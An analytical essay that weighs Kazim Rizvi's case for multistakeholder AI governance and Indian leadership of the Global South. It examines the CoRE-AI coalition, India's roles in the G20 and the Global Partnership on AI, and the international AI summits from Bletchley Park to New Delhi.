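# Kazim Rizvi on India, the Global South and international AI governance

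## Who Kazim Rizvi is and what he argues

Kazim Rizvi is an Indian lawyer and policy writer, and the founding director of The Dialogue, a technology-policy think tank in New Delhi. Much of his recent work is on AI governance, which includes the laws, technical standards, voluntary codes and international meetings meant to shape how AI develops and who benefits from it. He argues that companies, researchers and civil society groups should work together on AI governance and advise governments jointly, and that India can lead other developing countries in responsible AI.

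Europe and North America produced most of the early initiatives on AI governance. In 2020 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, and The Future Society, a non-profit, counted 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, reports that 58 percent of them came from those two regions. The count is old and does not measure how influential each initiative was.

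Before The Dialogue, Rizvi worked with the British High Commission. He is also a regular columnist and television commentator, according to his Berlin Science Week profile. He addresses foreign audiences too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists a September 2025 panel on the Global South and American AI policy on its page *Kazim Rizvi*.

The Dialogue does research, talks to government, trains people and runs public outreach, according to the University of Leeds's *Professor Subhajit Basu appointed International Advisor of The Dialogue*. In that announcement Basu, a law professor, said he hoped to "amplify the collective voice of the Global South". SCC Online's *The Dialogue*, which introduces the think tank's column on that legal site, lists privacy, encryption, online safety, e-commerce and online gaming among its subjects besides AI. It also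 mentions a 2021 University of Pennsylvania ranking that put The Dialogue among ten think tanks to watch. Neither of these profiles names a funder, nor does Inc42's *Kazim Rizvi*. The omission matters more because The Dialogue also runs a coalition whose members include some of the companies that AI rules would bind.

### Four terms

The Global South is the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, considered as a group in world politics. Some writers use "Global Majority" for roughly the same countries. In multistakeholder governance, companies, researchers and civil society make rules alongside governments. Governance is inclusive when the countries and groups that AI affects help set its rules, including those that do not build the leading models. It is development-focused when it prioritizes access to AI and its use for health, farming, education and growth,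 as well as controlling risks.

The last three terms describe separate things, though people often treat them as a package. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the United Nations as the main forum with universal representation, but a treaty that governments negotiated there behind closed doors would include every country and no company or charity. The Partnership on AI, by contrast, began as an alliance of large, competing technology firms, as Fortune (2016) reported, and now includes universities and civil society groups, but countries as such have no seat. A development focus requires neither kind of breadth. In India's national AI strategy, the government policy body NITI Aayog chose healthcare, agriculture and education as fields for AI, and any government could write a similar plan alone.

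The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, came closer to having all three qualities. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, academia and elsewhere, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Brookings reports that the consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Inviting more kinds of participant can therefore pull the agenda away from development, which is a problem for anyone who wants governance to be both multistakeholder and development-focused.

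### The column of August 2024

Rizvi set out his general case in *The Complexity and Impact of AI*, a short signed column published on the Indian news site Storyboard18 on 5 August 2024. It came out twenty days after his coalition's launch, which helps explain why its last paragraph introduces the coalition to readers. He gives the coalition "30+ members", which fits the column's date, since reporters used that figure at the launch in mid-July and the figure was 35 by the end of September.

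Rizvi starts from the premise that AI brings innovation, efficiency and growth, but also harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to safety. Hardly anyone in the debate would object to this, and it doesn't settle much, since a person could accept it and still want to leave governance entirely to a regulator.

Rizvi's argument depends more on his next premise. He writes that developers, policymakers, academics and civil society groups are each working on responsible AI "on their own terms", and that working in silos produces disjointed policy, inconsistent standards and gaps in regulation. He gives no example. The worry has support at the international level. In *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, a brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, Narayanan and Danish (2026) call for more coherence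 among global AI processes, with Global South participants fairly included.

But standards can also diverge because groups want different things, not only because they don't know what the others are doing. A shared forum is a good remedy for lack of information, but it won't by itself bring together a cloud company that prefers a voluntary code and a privacy group that wants a statute. Rizvi addresses the lack of information but not the conflict of interest, which is harder to resolve.

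His third premise is that joint bodies pool knowledge, spread good practice, give policymakers better advice and build public trust. The claim about knowledge seems plausible, because a ministry drafting rules for medical AI would benefit from hearing from a hospital and a developer together. The claim about trust is less straightforward, because Rizvi ties trust to a show of "transparency and accountability", and a coalition earns that kind of trust only if outsiders can see what it decided and hold someone responsible for it.

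He supports this premise with two existing bodies, the Partnership on AI and "the AI Alliance in the UK". The second is probably the AI Alliance that began in 2023 as a global group of developers, researchers and companies. Rediff's *AI Alliance Expands with Infosys, IIT Madras & More* names IBM, Meta and IIT Bombay, an Indian engineering institute, among its founding members. If so, Rizvi wrongly placed it in the UK and missed an Indian founding member that would have helped his case. The larger weakness is that his examples show only that such coalitions exist, not that they work. He credits neither body with a specific result, such as a standard that companies adopted or a harm that someone prevented.

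Last, Rizvi expects the coalition's work to highlight India's "unique experiences" and make the country a leader in responsible AI within the Global South. This is a large claim, and he gives it one sentence. India's experience might well be useful to Kenya or Indonesia, but those countries would have to want it, and he gives no reason in the column why they would prefer an Indian model to one of their own. The coalition he describes is Indian in its purpose, and he mentions no partner elsewhere in the Global South.

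Officials had been making the same claim. At the coalition's launch, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the world expects India to lead "especially on behalf of the Global South". When the government announced its AI guidelines sixteen months later, it said it hoped the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme to build up the country's AI, would "inspire many nations" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). These statements express India's ambition to lead, and evidence that other countries follow it would have to come from their governments.

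In the column, Rizvi argues for multistakeholder governance and adds a claim about India. He says very little about development beyond mentioning growth, and nothing about whether African or Latin American governments should have more say in international rules. His August column matches what he said at the July launch, where he stressed the need for diverse perspectives and the chance to show off Indian innovation, but two statements three weeks apart are not enough to tell whether his view has changed.

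### CoRE-AI, his worked example

The Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI) launched in July 2024 with more than 30 members, and The Dialogue serves as its secretariat. The Hindu's report, *Google, Microsoft, Infosys, IIM B and Indian AI startups form new major coalition*, also lists as members Amazon Web Services, Ashoka University and startups such as CoRover.ai, the maker of BharatGPT. The American analytics company SAS joined that September (SAS, 2024).

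Dixit (2024), in *CoRE-AI*, a launch report for Business Today, lists the coalition's four working groups: one promotes Indian AI innovation, one drafts governance frameworks, one deals with human-centred AI, and one deals with data protection and privacy. The coalition's stated aims include voluntary industry guidelines and public-private partnerships, which companies tend to like, as well as "robust" regulation, work on bias and protection of user privacy, which they may not. The coalition told The Hindu that it favours a "principles-based approach" built on risk assessments, so that rules can vary with how the technology is used.

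The CoRE-AI membership that Rizvi describes includes startups, academia, civil society and industry, but not government. Krishnan sent a video message welcoming outside contributions. Under the strict definition of multistakeholder governance, these groups make rules alongside governments. CoRE-AI and the Partnership on AI have the more modest role of forming a joint position and taking it to the state. That role is legitimate, but it means the benefits Rizvi expects depend on whether ministries listen, which his argument does not address.

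Four months before CoRE-AI was formed, twelve research institutions and think tanks set up the AI Knowledge Consortium, which also championed a multistakeholder approach. Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and CoRover took part in the consortium's launch, according to Storyboard18's *12 Research institutions, think-tanks join forces to form AI Knowledge Consortium* (2024), and all four later joined CoRE-AI. This makes it hard to accept the description of CoRE-AI, in some coverage, as the first major coalition of its kind in India. The description may hold on a narrow reading, since the consortium's founders were research bodies and the companies were participants. Still, forming two overlapping coalitions within half a year added, in a small way, to the fragmentation that such coalitions are meant to fix.

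CoRE-AI's output is the obvious test of the premise about pooled knowledge. Rizvi promised a "comprehensive knowledge repository" on developing and using AI responsibly. The announcements and press reports from the coalition's first three months describe its members, working groups and intentions, but mention no finished guideline or repository. The column's main example is therefore a plan, though it would be unfair to call the coalition a failure so early.

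Rizvi's colleagues at The Dialogue had done substantive work before then. In *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India*, Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues (2023) proposed an "ecosystem approach" to responsible AI. Rizvi is not one of the paper's four authors, so it can't be taken as a statement of his views.

### A seat at the table and a hand on the agenda

The sharpest objection to this argument comes from people who agree with most of it. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) wrote as staff of two organisations. One is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), itself a multistakeholder body that includes technology companies, academics and human rights groups. The other is the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), a research centre at National Law University Delhi. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, published in March 2026, describes a "participation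 paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels and in sessions but largely keep it out of setting the agenda and making decisions.

They criticise the series of international AI summits, not Rizvi or CoRE-AI, but the mechanism they describe is general. The host decides who attends and on what terms, without negotiating with the guests. There is no settled procedure for getting written contributions into the final text. Nobody tracks whether promises are kept, so a group that spoke and was ignored cannot show it. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford Martin School briefing, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) likewise found that hosts still drive the agendas and that the secretariat is ad hoc.

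In domestic policy, too, people can participate without having influence. When India drew up its AI guidelines, one committee wrote a draft, the public commented, and a second committee reviewed the comments and settled the final text. Abhishek Singh, who heads IndiaAI, called the comments "a clear sign of strong engagement", the Press Information Bureau reported. That may be right, but the number of comments only measures participation. To measure influence, one would have to compare the draft with the final version and see whose comments changed it.

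This only slightly weakens Rizvi's claim about knowledge, because an expert who has no vote can still tell a minister something useful. It does more to weaken his claims about balance and accountability. For a coalition to reconcile innovation with "societal values", as Rizvi hopes, the people who speak for those values need some power to change the outcome, and being in the room does not give them that power.

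A decent counterargument is that a seat with little influence is worth more when few seats are available, and that groups with no standing rarely get to set an agenda later. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, observe that avenues for multinational and multistakeholder cooperation are shrinking fast, so they treat the UN meeting as a rare opportunity. Hickok and colleagues would probably agree, since they want to strengthen these forums rather than leave them. They point to older internet governance institutions, such as the Internet Governance Forum, as working models for taking in outside contributions.

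Rizvi wrote his column nineteen months before the critics' article, and he does not anticipate their objection. He comes closest to answering it when he says that this kind of engagement demonstrates transparency and accountability, but that assumes what the critics dispute.

The same question applies inside CoRE-AI, where some evidence suggests that companies could dominate. Both executive committee members whom Dixit names come from industry. Suparna Singh runs the startup Frammer AI, and Sangeeta Gupta is a vice-president of NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology sector. CDO Magazine (2024) reported that the coalition aims to make government understand how industry, academia and startups approach AI regulation, an aim that leaves out civil society. Google and Microsoft can also assign policy staff to every working group, which a university department or a small charity usually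 can't.

None of this proves that industry has captured the coalition. The two named officers are only part of the committee, and companies have different interests. An Indian startup that rents computing power from Amazon, for example, may want rules that Amazon would resist. Companies also know things about their systems that nobody else does, so a coalition without them would give worse advice. Whether industry controls the coalition depends on procedures that neither Rizvi's column nor the launch reports explain, such as who pays for the secretariat, who approves drafts, and whether a member who disagrees can publish a dissent.

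## India's leadership of the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, 2023–24

Rizvi wrote in August 2024 that India could become a leader in responsible AI within the Global South. By then, India had already had two chances to lead. It had held the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, for the year to November 2023, and it was more than halfway through a year as lead chair of GPAI. No column, paper or speech by Rizvi about either role has come to light.

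Rizvi moderated a panel called "Applications of AI in Priority Sectors" at GPAI's New Delhi summit in December 2023. India Education Diary (2023) reported that the keynote speakers were the heads of the payments company Paytm and of Invest India, an investment agency. GPAI (2023) listed the panel in its agenda as a side event on industry's adoption of AI in fields such as education, finance and healthcare. That subject belongs to the development side of AI policy. But moderators mostly ask questions, so the panel doesn't show what Rizvi wanted India to do as GPAI's chair.

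Rizvi published his August column a month after ministers met in New Delhi to reorganise GPAI, but he took both his examples of useful collaboration from elsewhere. GPAI would have been an obvious third, since it brings outside experts together with governments and India was chairing it. Perhaps he saw it as diplomacy, and so as different from a coalition of companies and charities. He offered no plan for the G20 or GPAI that one could check against the results, so those results can only be used to test his general claim about India.

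### What the G20 agreed

In June 2023, during India's presidency of the G20, the group's think-tank network published a brief arguing that AI governance initiatives did not reflect the realities of the Global South (T20 India, 2023). The brief called for the G20 to lead a reform that would give developing countries a larger part in global rule-making.

In the New Delhi Leaders' Declaration of September 2023, the G20 leaders pledged only to "work together to promote international cooperation" on AI and to keep discussing its international governance. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge quotes that pledge in an article on 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. The researchers found no language describing AI as a race or rivalry under any presidency. The cooperative tone was therefore normal for the G20, so India can't take much credit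 for it.

The leaders also promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that maximises AI's benefits while taking its risks into account. This wording puts the benefits first but gives no test for when a risk is serious enough to justify a restriction. The European Union, a G20 member, was then negotiating a binding AI law, while India had none. Both could agree to the wording without changing their policies, which probably explains why everyone accepted it. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, judged in its commentary *The G20 Summit* that consensus on AI had "proved elusive".

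The same commentary called the G20's framework for digital public infrastructure a signature achievement for India. The term means shared digital systems, such as India's Aadhaar identity numbers and UPI payments, on which governments and companies can build services. India already had these systems working at home and could offer them to other countries. At the same summit, the G20 admitted the African Union as a permanent member, which did more for African representation than anything in the passage on AI.

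Indian officials hoped AI would follow the same path. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister for IT, wrote in GPAI's (2024) report on the July 2024 meeting that other nations wanted to copy India's digital infrastructure and that its AI solutions would have "the same future". But Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT, told the meeting that the infrastructure model could not by itself give a country strategic autonomy in AI. He warned that India risked becoming a "digital colony".

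Sharma's doubt seems well founded. A state can commission a payments system and run it cheaply, but advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which India had to import. Sunil Gupta, who runs the data-centre company Yotta, told the same meeting that such chips were scarce and costly in India. If India is short of the main input, it has less to share with poorer countries than it had with payments. It can still share applications, such as tools for farmers or regional languages, which many governments may want most.

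### When India chaired GPAI

GPAI began in June 2020 with 15 members, including India, and later grew to 29, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI*. Every member sits on its council. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023) explains that the outgoing, current and incoming hosts of the annual summit share the chair. A country therefore helps chair GPAI for three years and leads it in the second.

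This rotation accounts for the different dates in circulation. The Observer Research Foundation has India taking the chair in November 2022, the magazine Swarajya, in *As new chair of the Global Partnership on AI*, gives it "the chair for 2023", and The Hindu gives 2024. Each date marks a different stage:

- **November 2022:** members elected India as the next council chair, and it took over symbolically at a meeting in Tokyo.
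- **2023:** India was incoming support chair, a title that the prime minister's website, narendramodi.in (2023), uses, while Japan led.
- **2024:** India was lead chair. Access Partnership starts this term in November 2023.

India's record as leader therefore comes mostly from 2024, though it also hosted the December 2023 summit. Its stated aim appears in the programme for an October 2023 session, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Open Forum 111 GPAI* (2023), where an Indian speaker was due to explain how GPAI could become more inclusive and its work more relevant to the Global South.

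### From 29 members to 44

Firstpost's *GPAI 2023* (2023) reported that all 29 members adopted a ministerial declaration at the December summit. They made agriculture a new "thematic priority", according to *The GPAI New Delhi declaration attempts to find a balance*, a summary by the Indian exam-coaching firm Vajiram & Ravi. This was a small move towards development, since farming employs far more people in poor countries than in rich ones. The ministers also promised to seek members among low- and middle-income countries and to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity".

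Seven months later, meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, GPAI's members gave up much of that independence by joining it to the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they recalled the promise about identity and then announced the "integrated partnership". The change was smaller than it sounds, because the OECD had supported GPAI from the start and provided its secretariat.

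The new partnership had 44 countries. Jerry Sheehan, an OECD director, told the meeting that 38 of them belonged to the OECD and six did not. Those six (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) were already in GPAI. The ministers had added every remaining OECD member to GPAI's 29 existing members, so the share of countries from outside the OECD fell from about 21 percent to about 14 percent.

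A count by region is slightly more favorable to India. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment counted "merely four" Global South members, including India. The merger brought in three Latin American OECD members, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Adding them to Carnegie's four makes seven of 44 members, or 16 percent, up from 14 percent, though Chile is a doubtful case because it is a high-income country. No African or Asian country joined through the merger.

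Mahaveer Singhvi, an official at India's foreign ministry, told the July meeting that more than 119 countries had never taken part in any global discussion of AI. The merger combined two existing groups, so it could not bring in any of those countries. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the partnership "initially" had 44 countries and aimed to add developing ones, so the July figures are a starting point. They are also weak evidence of how hard India tried to add members, because India shared the chair with two other governments and could not admit countries alone.

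### The terms of entry

Vaishnaw made that aim conditional on new members committing to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a non-binding 2019 text recommending that governments promote AI that is fair, transparent, safe and accountable. Existing members admit new ones by consensus, so in practice any of the 44 governments can keep an applicant out. Most of those governments are rich, and the merger added more rich ones.

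India is not a member of the OECD, but it accepted the Recommendation's values when it helped found GPAI. Other large developing countries, including Brazil, China, Indonesia and South Africa, endorsed the G20's 2019 AI principles, which draw on the OECD text. An applicant might therefore agree with all of the Recommendation but still object that it had no part in writing it.

UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and nearly every country is a member. In the July declaration, the ministers reaffirmed both this text and the OECD's, but named only the OECD's as the basis of the partnership. If they had let countries join by committing to either text, an African government could have joined on terms it had helped to negotiate.

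There is a practical case for their choice. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from an Indian defence institute, notes that UNESCO's text was little implemented, partly because it could not be enforced and the United States had not signed up to it. The OECD also had staff and data to offer. Sheehan said that its AI Policy Observatory collects information from more than 70 jurisdictions and that 400 to 500 experts worked on its AI projects, against about 250 at GPAI. An applicant gets more through the OECD than UNESCO's text alone could provide, but the OECD's larger group of experts may also have more influence on the joint agenda.

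The effect of China's absence from GPAI is harder to judge. China was not a member, and the merger did not change that. MP-IDSA argues that leaving China out narrowed GPAI's norms to those of like-minded countries, and adds that GPAI has no mechanism for holding its members to account. India's IndiaAI portal describes GPAI's purpose partly in terms of "shared democratic values", which are hard to reconcile with one-party rule. A forum that admitted China might have had to drop that language. The G20 included China, and G20 leaders agreed on little about AI beyond general principles.

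India thus chaired a group that had already chosen shared values over broad membership. That choice disadvantages developing countries that use both Chinese and American technology and don't want to pick a side. ITIF lists Rizvi on a September 2025 panel about bringing the Global South into an American AI alliance and containing China's technological influence in those countries. The organisers chose that framing, and Rizvi may not share it.

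### A wider forum, or someone else's

The favourable view of India's chair rests on the influence that six countries outside the OECD gained in the partnership, which matters more than an invitation to speak. The ministers agreed that all members, whether or not they belonged to the OECD, would take part equally in decisions and set work priorities by consensus. India, Brazil and Senegal therefore got an equal say in AI work that the OECD might otherwise have done without them, and each can block a priority it dislikes. The ministers also kept outside experts involved by merging the two bodies' expert groups.

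Vijayakumar, a consultant at the policy institute RIS, reviewed the AI policies of nine countries, including Argentina and Qatar, for shared ethical principles. She concludes that backing an India-led, development-centred model may serve the Global South best. Shared principles would make such a model easier to build, but they don't show that the other eight countries want India to lead it. RIS is also likely to favour Indian leadership because it is linked to India's foreign ministry.

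Better evidence comes from a roundtable at the July 2024 meeting, where India invited other developing countries to speak. Brazil and Senegal were already GPAI members, but Cuba, Malaysia, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Sri Lanka were not. According to the official report, the participants appreciated India's efforts to represent the Global South. This praise is weak evidence because it comes from the hosts' own report, but the report contains less flattering material too.

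Namibia's high commissioner wanted a new organisation devoted to AI in the Global South, and hoped that Namibia would represent the region's interests in global forums. Morocco also wanted a new body, but one that was global rather than limited to the Global South. Malaysia preferred to make better use of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. South Africa's representative complained that AI forums were multiplying mainly in the Global North and called on the South to unite. The report's summaries of these speeches don't mention anyone asking to join GPAI, although Krishnan, of India's IT ministry, had called for more Global South members in his keynote.

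These governments wanted more say and more cooperation, and several welcomed India's help. They did not agree on a forum, and at least one itself wanted to speak for the group.

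## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A country needed the consent of every member to join GPAI, but only an invitation from the host to attend an AI summit. The summits began in 2023 and have taken place once a year since. India co-chaired the third and hosted the fourth. A host has far more control over the agenda than one of GPAI's three chairs, so the summits are a better test of Rizvi's claim that India can lead the Global South on AI. No statement by Rizvi on any of the four summits was found, though he writes columns regularly and may well have published one.

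### From safety to inclusion

In November 2023, more than 150 officials, company leaders and academics met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The countries present warned that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Atlantic Council, 2025). India and China signed the warning.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Velasco and colleagues count these commitments among the summit series' early achievements. In his August column, published less than three months after the summit, Rizvi listed threats to safety as one of several harms, alongside discrimination and loss of privacy. This is closer to the agenda India later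 chose than to Bletchley's.

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, which had a broader agenda than the earlier summits. Sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed a declaration on "sustainable and inclusive" AI that called for accessible and affordable technology. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, declined to sign, as did the United Kingdom. The two countries cited concerns about practical enforcement and national security, according to Business Today's *France AI Action Summit 2025* (2025).

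Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the Paris summit that India was building a language model suited to its diversity and was ready to share its experience with others. He also mentioned the fear that machines might surpass human intelligence, and replied that only humans hold the key to their future, according to the text released by the Prime Minister's Office. This reassurance leaves open what governments should do if the fear proves justified.

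### An American alliance and an Indian bridge

ITIF's *What It Will Take to Bring the Global South* (2025) lists Rizvi as one of four panellists at a webinar on 16 September 2025. The others came from the chipmaker Qualcomm, the Carnegie Endowment and a group called The DoT Network. Neither ITIF nor the moderator's announcement reports what Rizvi said.

The webinar took its subject from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which proposed exporting the whole American "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to countries willing to join an American alliance. In the announcement, *What It Will Take to Bring the Global South*, Omaar (2025) argued that Washington would have to offer these countries something lasting in return. She suggested help with local skills and national development goals, and reliable access to the technology. She also advised against turning AI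 into a "values contest". Her recommendations suit a development-focused view of governance, but the webinar's other aim, containing China's influence, is harder to reconcile with the idea of India as a bridge.

That depends, though, on which two sides India would connect. Omaar and Kertai (2026), in *Event Recap*, describe India as positioning itself between the advanced AI economies and the Global South. That position could be useful to an American alliance, since India could adapt American technology for poorer countries and tell Washington what they need. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute described a different role, telling NBC News in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that India is the country most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China. India can't easily reject that idea while helping the United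 States contain China.

India kept both the United States and China on board at the New Delhi summit. Ratna's *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy* describes how Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, used the summit to present the American export programme. China still endorsed the summit's declaration. India managed this partly because the declaration required little of either country. A rule on whose chips or models a country may buy would have forced a choice between them.

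### What The Dialogue did

In early February 2026, The Dialogue and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation held an official pre-summit event in Washington, sponsored by Google. The event shows that the two organisers thought adoption, computing power and governance mattered most for American engagement. Omaar and Kertai's account of it doesn't mention Rizvi or attribute any demands to The Dialogue.

The first two panels discussed development at length. Han Sheng Chia of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, described Indian charities that use AI to help farmers spot pests and to advise pregnant women on when to seek care. He said people in many regions lack local infrastructure and simple interfaces, such as voice and text messages, more than they lack a powerful model. Jeffrey Bean of ORF America proposed running India's data centres on recertified older chips, which are good enough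 for everyday applications. This would partly ease the shortage that Indian speakers complained of at GPAI's July 2024 meeting.

The governance panel was narrower, with speakers from Google, Amazon Web Services, the Indian conglomerate Mahindra and a forum that promotes US–India business ties. They asked for predictable rules that support innovation, and the Amazon speaker warned governments against using digital sovereignty as a cover for protectionism. Omaar and Kertai name no academic or civil society speaker on this panel. Rizvi argues that those groups should advise governments jointly with companies, so it is odd that his think tank, The Dialogue, helped convene a governance discussion without them, though it may not have chosen the speakers.

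At the summit, Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue sat on a panel with two Indian members of parliament and Mahaveer Singhvi of the foreign ministry. Khatter (2026) reports in *THE TALK*, a bulletin from the Indian policy group CUTS International, that the speakers stressed India's preference for light regulation with guardrails. They recommended involving outside groups early, piloting policies, and setting up ways to test and certify AI systems. Khatter presents these as the panel's conclusions, so it isn't clear which of them Sahiba proposed. The call for early involvement is close to Rizvi's 2024 argument.

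A session on the same day bears more directly on his claim about Indian leadership. Officials from Uganda, Indonesia and South Africa, among others, discussed how developing countries could cooperate on AI policy. Their common problems included too little computing power and limits on moving data across borders. The proposals included shared policy handbooks, exchanges of skilled staff, joint audits and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. All the proposals were for cooperation among peers and didn't require a leader. Khatter lists nine panellists, one of them an Indian official.

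### What the declaration commits anyone to

The New Delhi Declaration covers seven themes, including access to AI resources, skills, science, social empowerment and trustworthy AI. Most of them come with a voluntary initiative:

- **Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI:** a framework for widening access to the basic resources that AI needs.
- **Global AI Impact Commons:** a platform where countries can find uses of AI that have worked elsewhere and copy them.
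- **Trusted AI Commons:** a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for making AI systems secure and reliable.

None of it binds. A government that endorsed the declaration and then did nothing would break no rule.

*The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (Sharma, 2026), written three days after the summit closed, gives the number of endorsements as 89. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* gives 88. A late signature would explain the difference. Both totals include international organisations as well as countries, so the number of governments is slightly lower.

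Critics emphasized the voluntary wording. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, drawing on a blog post by Marília Maciel, says that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary schemes because strong political commitments were lacking. It adds that the summit's new charters and platforms joined an already crowded field and may duplicate existing work. This is awkward for Rizvi's argument, since he wants collaboration to fix fragmentation and the summit may have increased it.

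In the summit's defence, Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* notes that no earlier summit had led to a binding agreement either. Softer wording also helped India win the endorsement of the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris. A stricter text might have lost their support, along with the access to American technology that many developing countries want.

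The reply adequately answers the complaint that the declaration isn't law, but it doesn't excuse the vagueness. The Seoul commitments were voluntary too, yet anyone can check whether a company has published its safety framework. The New Delhi declaration contains no government commitment that is as easy to check. This mostly hurts poorer countries, because wider access to computing power needs funding and no signatory is required to pay for it. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) reports that experts doubt the meeting and its declaration can change the course of international governance, though it welcomes the attention to digital divides.

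### Companies, crowds and the main stage

Apar Gupta, founder of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, said hotel rooms in Delhi had reached $6,000 a night. He predicted that the summit would put "power and profit" first, Computer Weekly reported.

The investment that companies promised gives his forecast some support, because a government that wants the money to arrive has a reason to regulate gently. *Views of PM Narendra Modi* (2026), an article in the Indian trade press, puts the summit's investment pledges at more than $200 billion. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists $15 billion from Google over five years, $17.5 billion from Microsoft over four, and $35 billion from Amazon by 2030. As the summit opened, India set aside $1.1 billion for start-ups in AI and other advanced technology, about a sixtieth of the three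 American companies' combined pledges.

But the figures overstate what the summit achieved. Amazon's figure covers its whole Indian business, and speakers at the Washington event were discussing Google's $15 billion hub before the summit began.

The best defence of the investment is that developing countries need it. At the Washington event, Behnaz Kibria of Google Cloud argued that data centres inside India let developers train models on sensitive data without sending it abroad. She has an obvious interest, but the point is sound where the law requires data to stay in the country. Still, hosting a data centre doesn't necessarily give India control over what happens inside it. 9DASHLINE argues that India's "public" digital infrastructure already relies too heavily on private companies, which weakens India's offer of an alternative to American or Chinese leadership. Emmanuel Macron, the French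 president, warned in New Delhi that countries could become data mines for foreign companies, according to Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*.

Opinions also differ on whom the summit was for. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that India admitted 300,000 people. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said the aim was to democratise the event. The programme also included critics of the industry, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group. She spoke in a session on competition where panellists worried about concentration in AI models and infrastructure and supported proportionate rules to restrain dominant firms in advance.

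But Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion article, says that most attendees could not get into the main day's programme, and that the programme left no time for dissent from the views of American and Indian technology executives. Both accounts can be true, because India admitted far more people than any earlier host, while executives still dominated the part that leaders attended and the media covered. Hickok and colleagues, who criticise how little power civil society has at these summits, nevertheless credit India with bringing a wider range of perspectives into the official programme.

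The executives' presence could have been useful. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* observes that technology chiefs attend the summits but ignore other forums on AI governance, so the host has a rare chance to ask them for something. In Seoul the hosts obtained safety frameworks. In New Delhi a group of leading developers agreed to share aggregated findings on how people use AI and to improve the testing of their models across languages and cultures. These commitments would help India and countries like it, but they require little of the companies.

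### Severe risks at a summit on impact

The AI Now Institute says the summits' original focus on safety was diluted, first into "action" in Paris and then into "impact" in New Delhi. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* likewise describes the New Delhi summit as continuing the Paris summit's move towards innovation and national AI champions. It adds that people working on AI ethics and safety now increasingly meet at events outside the main programme, such as AI Safety Connect.

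Some observers thought the change overdue. The DeepLearning.AI article welcomed a summit about computing, connectivity and competition after the "unrealistic science-fiction worries" of 2023. It doesn't explain why those worries were unrealistic, and more than two dozen governments, including India's, had taken them seriously enough to sign a statement about them. Pant (2026) makes a better case in *The AI Impact Summit 2026*, writing that India wanted to move the conversation from abstract anxieties to who benefits from AI, who is excluded and who sets the rules. A country whose clinics can't get useful AI is already losing out, and a summit devoted to frontier models offers it little.

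Pant's questions are compatible with taking severe risks seriously. If a powerful model helped someone carry out a major cyberattack, the damage could reach countries that had no part in building the model, and poorer ones would have fewer means to recover. They therefore have a stake in who sets the rules for dangerous models as well as in who gets access to useful ones. In his 2024 column, Rizvi names both growth and threats to safety, which is compatible with this view, but he does not say how to rank the two when they conflict.

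Safety remained on the summit's agenda. The Brookings writers who reported the crowds also list AI safety and testing among the themes of several discussions. The Indian government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD) reported a session on human oversight and risk-based regulation in *Trust Must Be Designed, Not Assumed* (2026), and another on safe AI in digital public infrastructure in *Global Leaders Emphasise Human-Centred Governance as AI Scales Across Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026). Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) mentions sessions on child protection, and speakers on the opening day warned of large crop losses if farming systems failed without safeguards.

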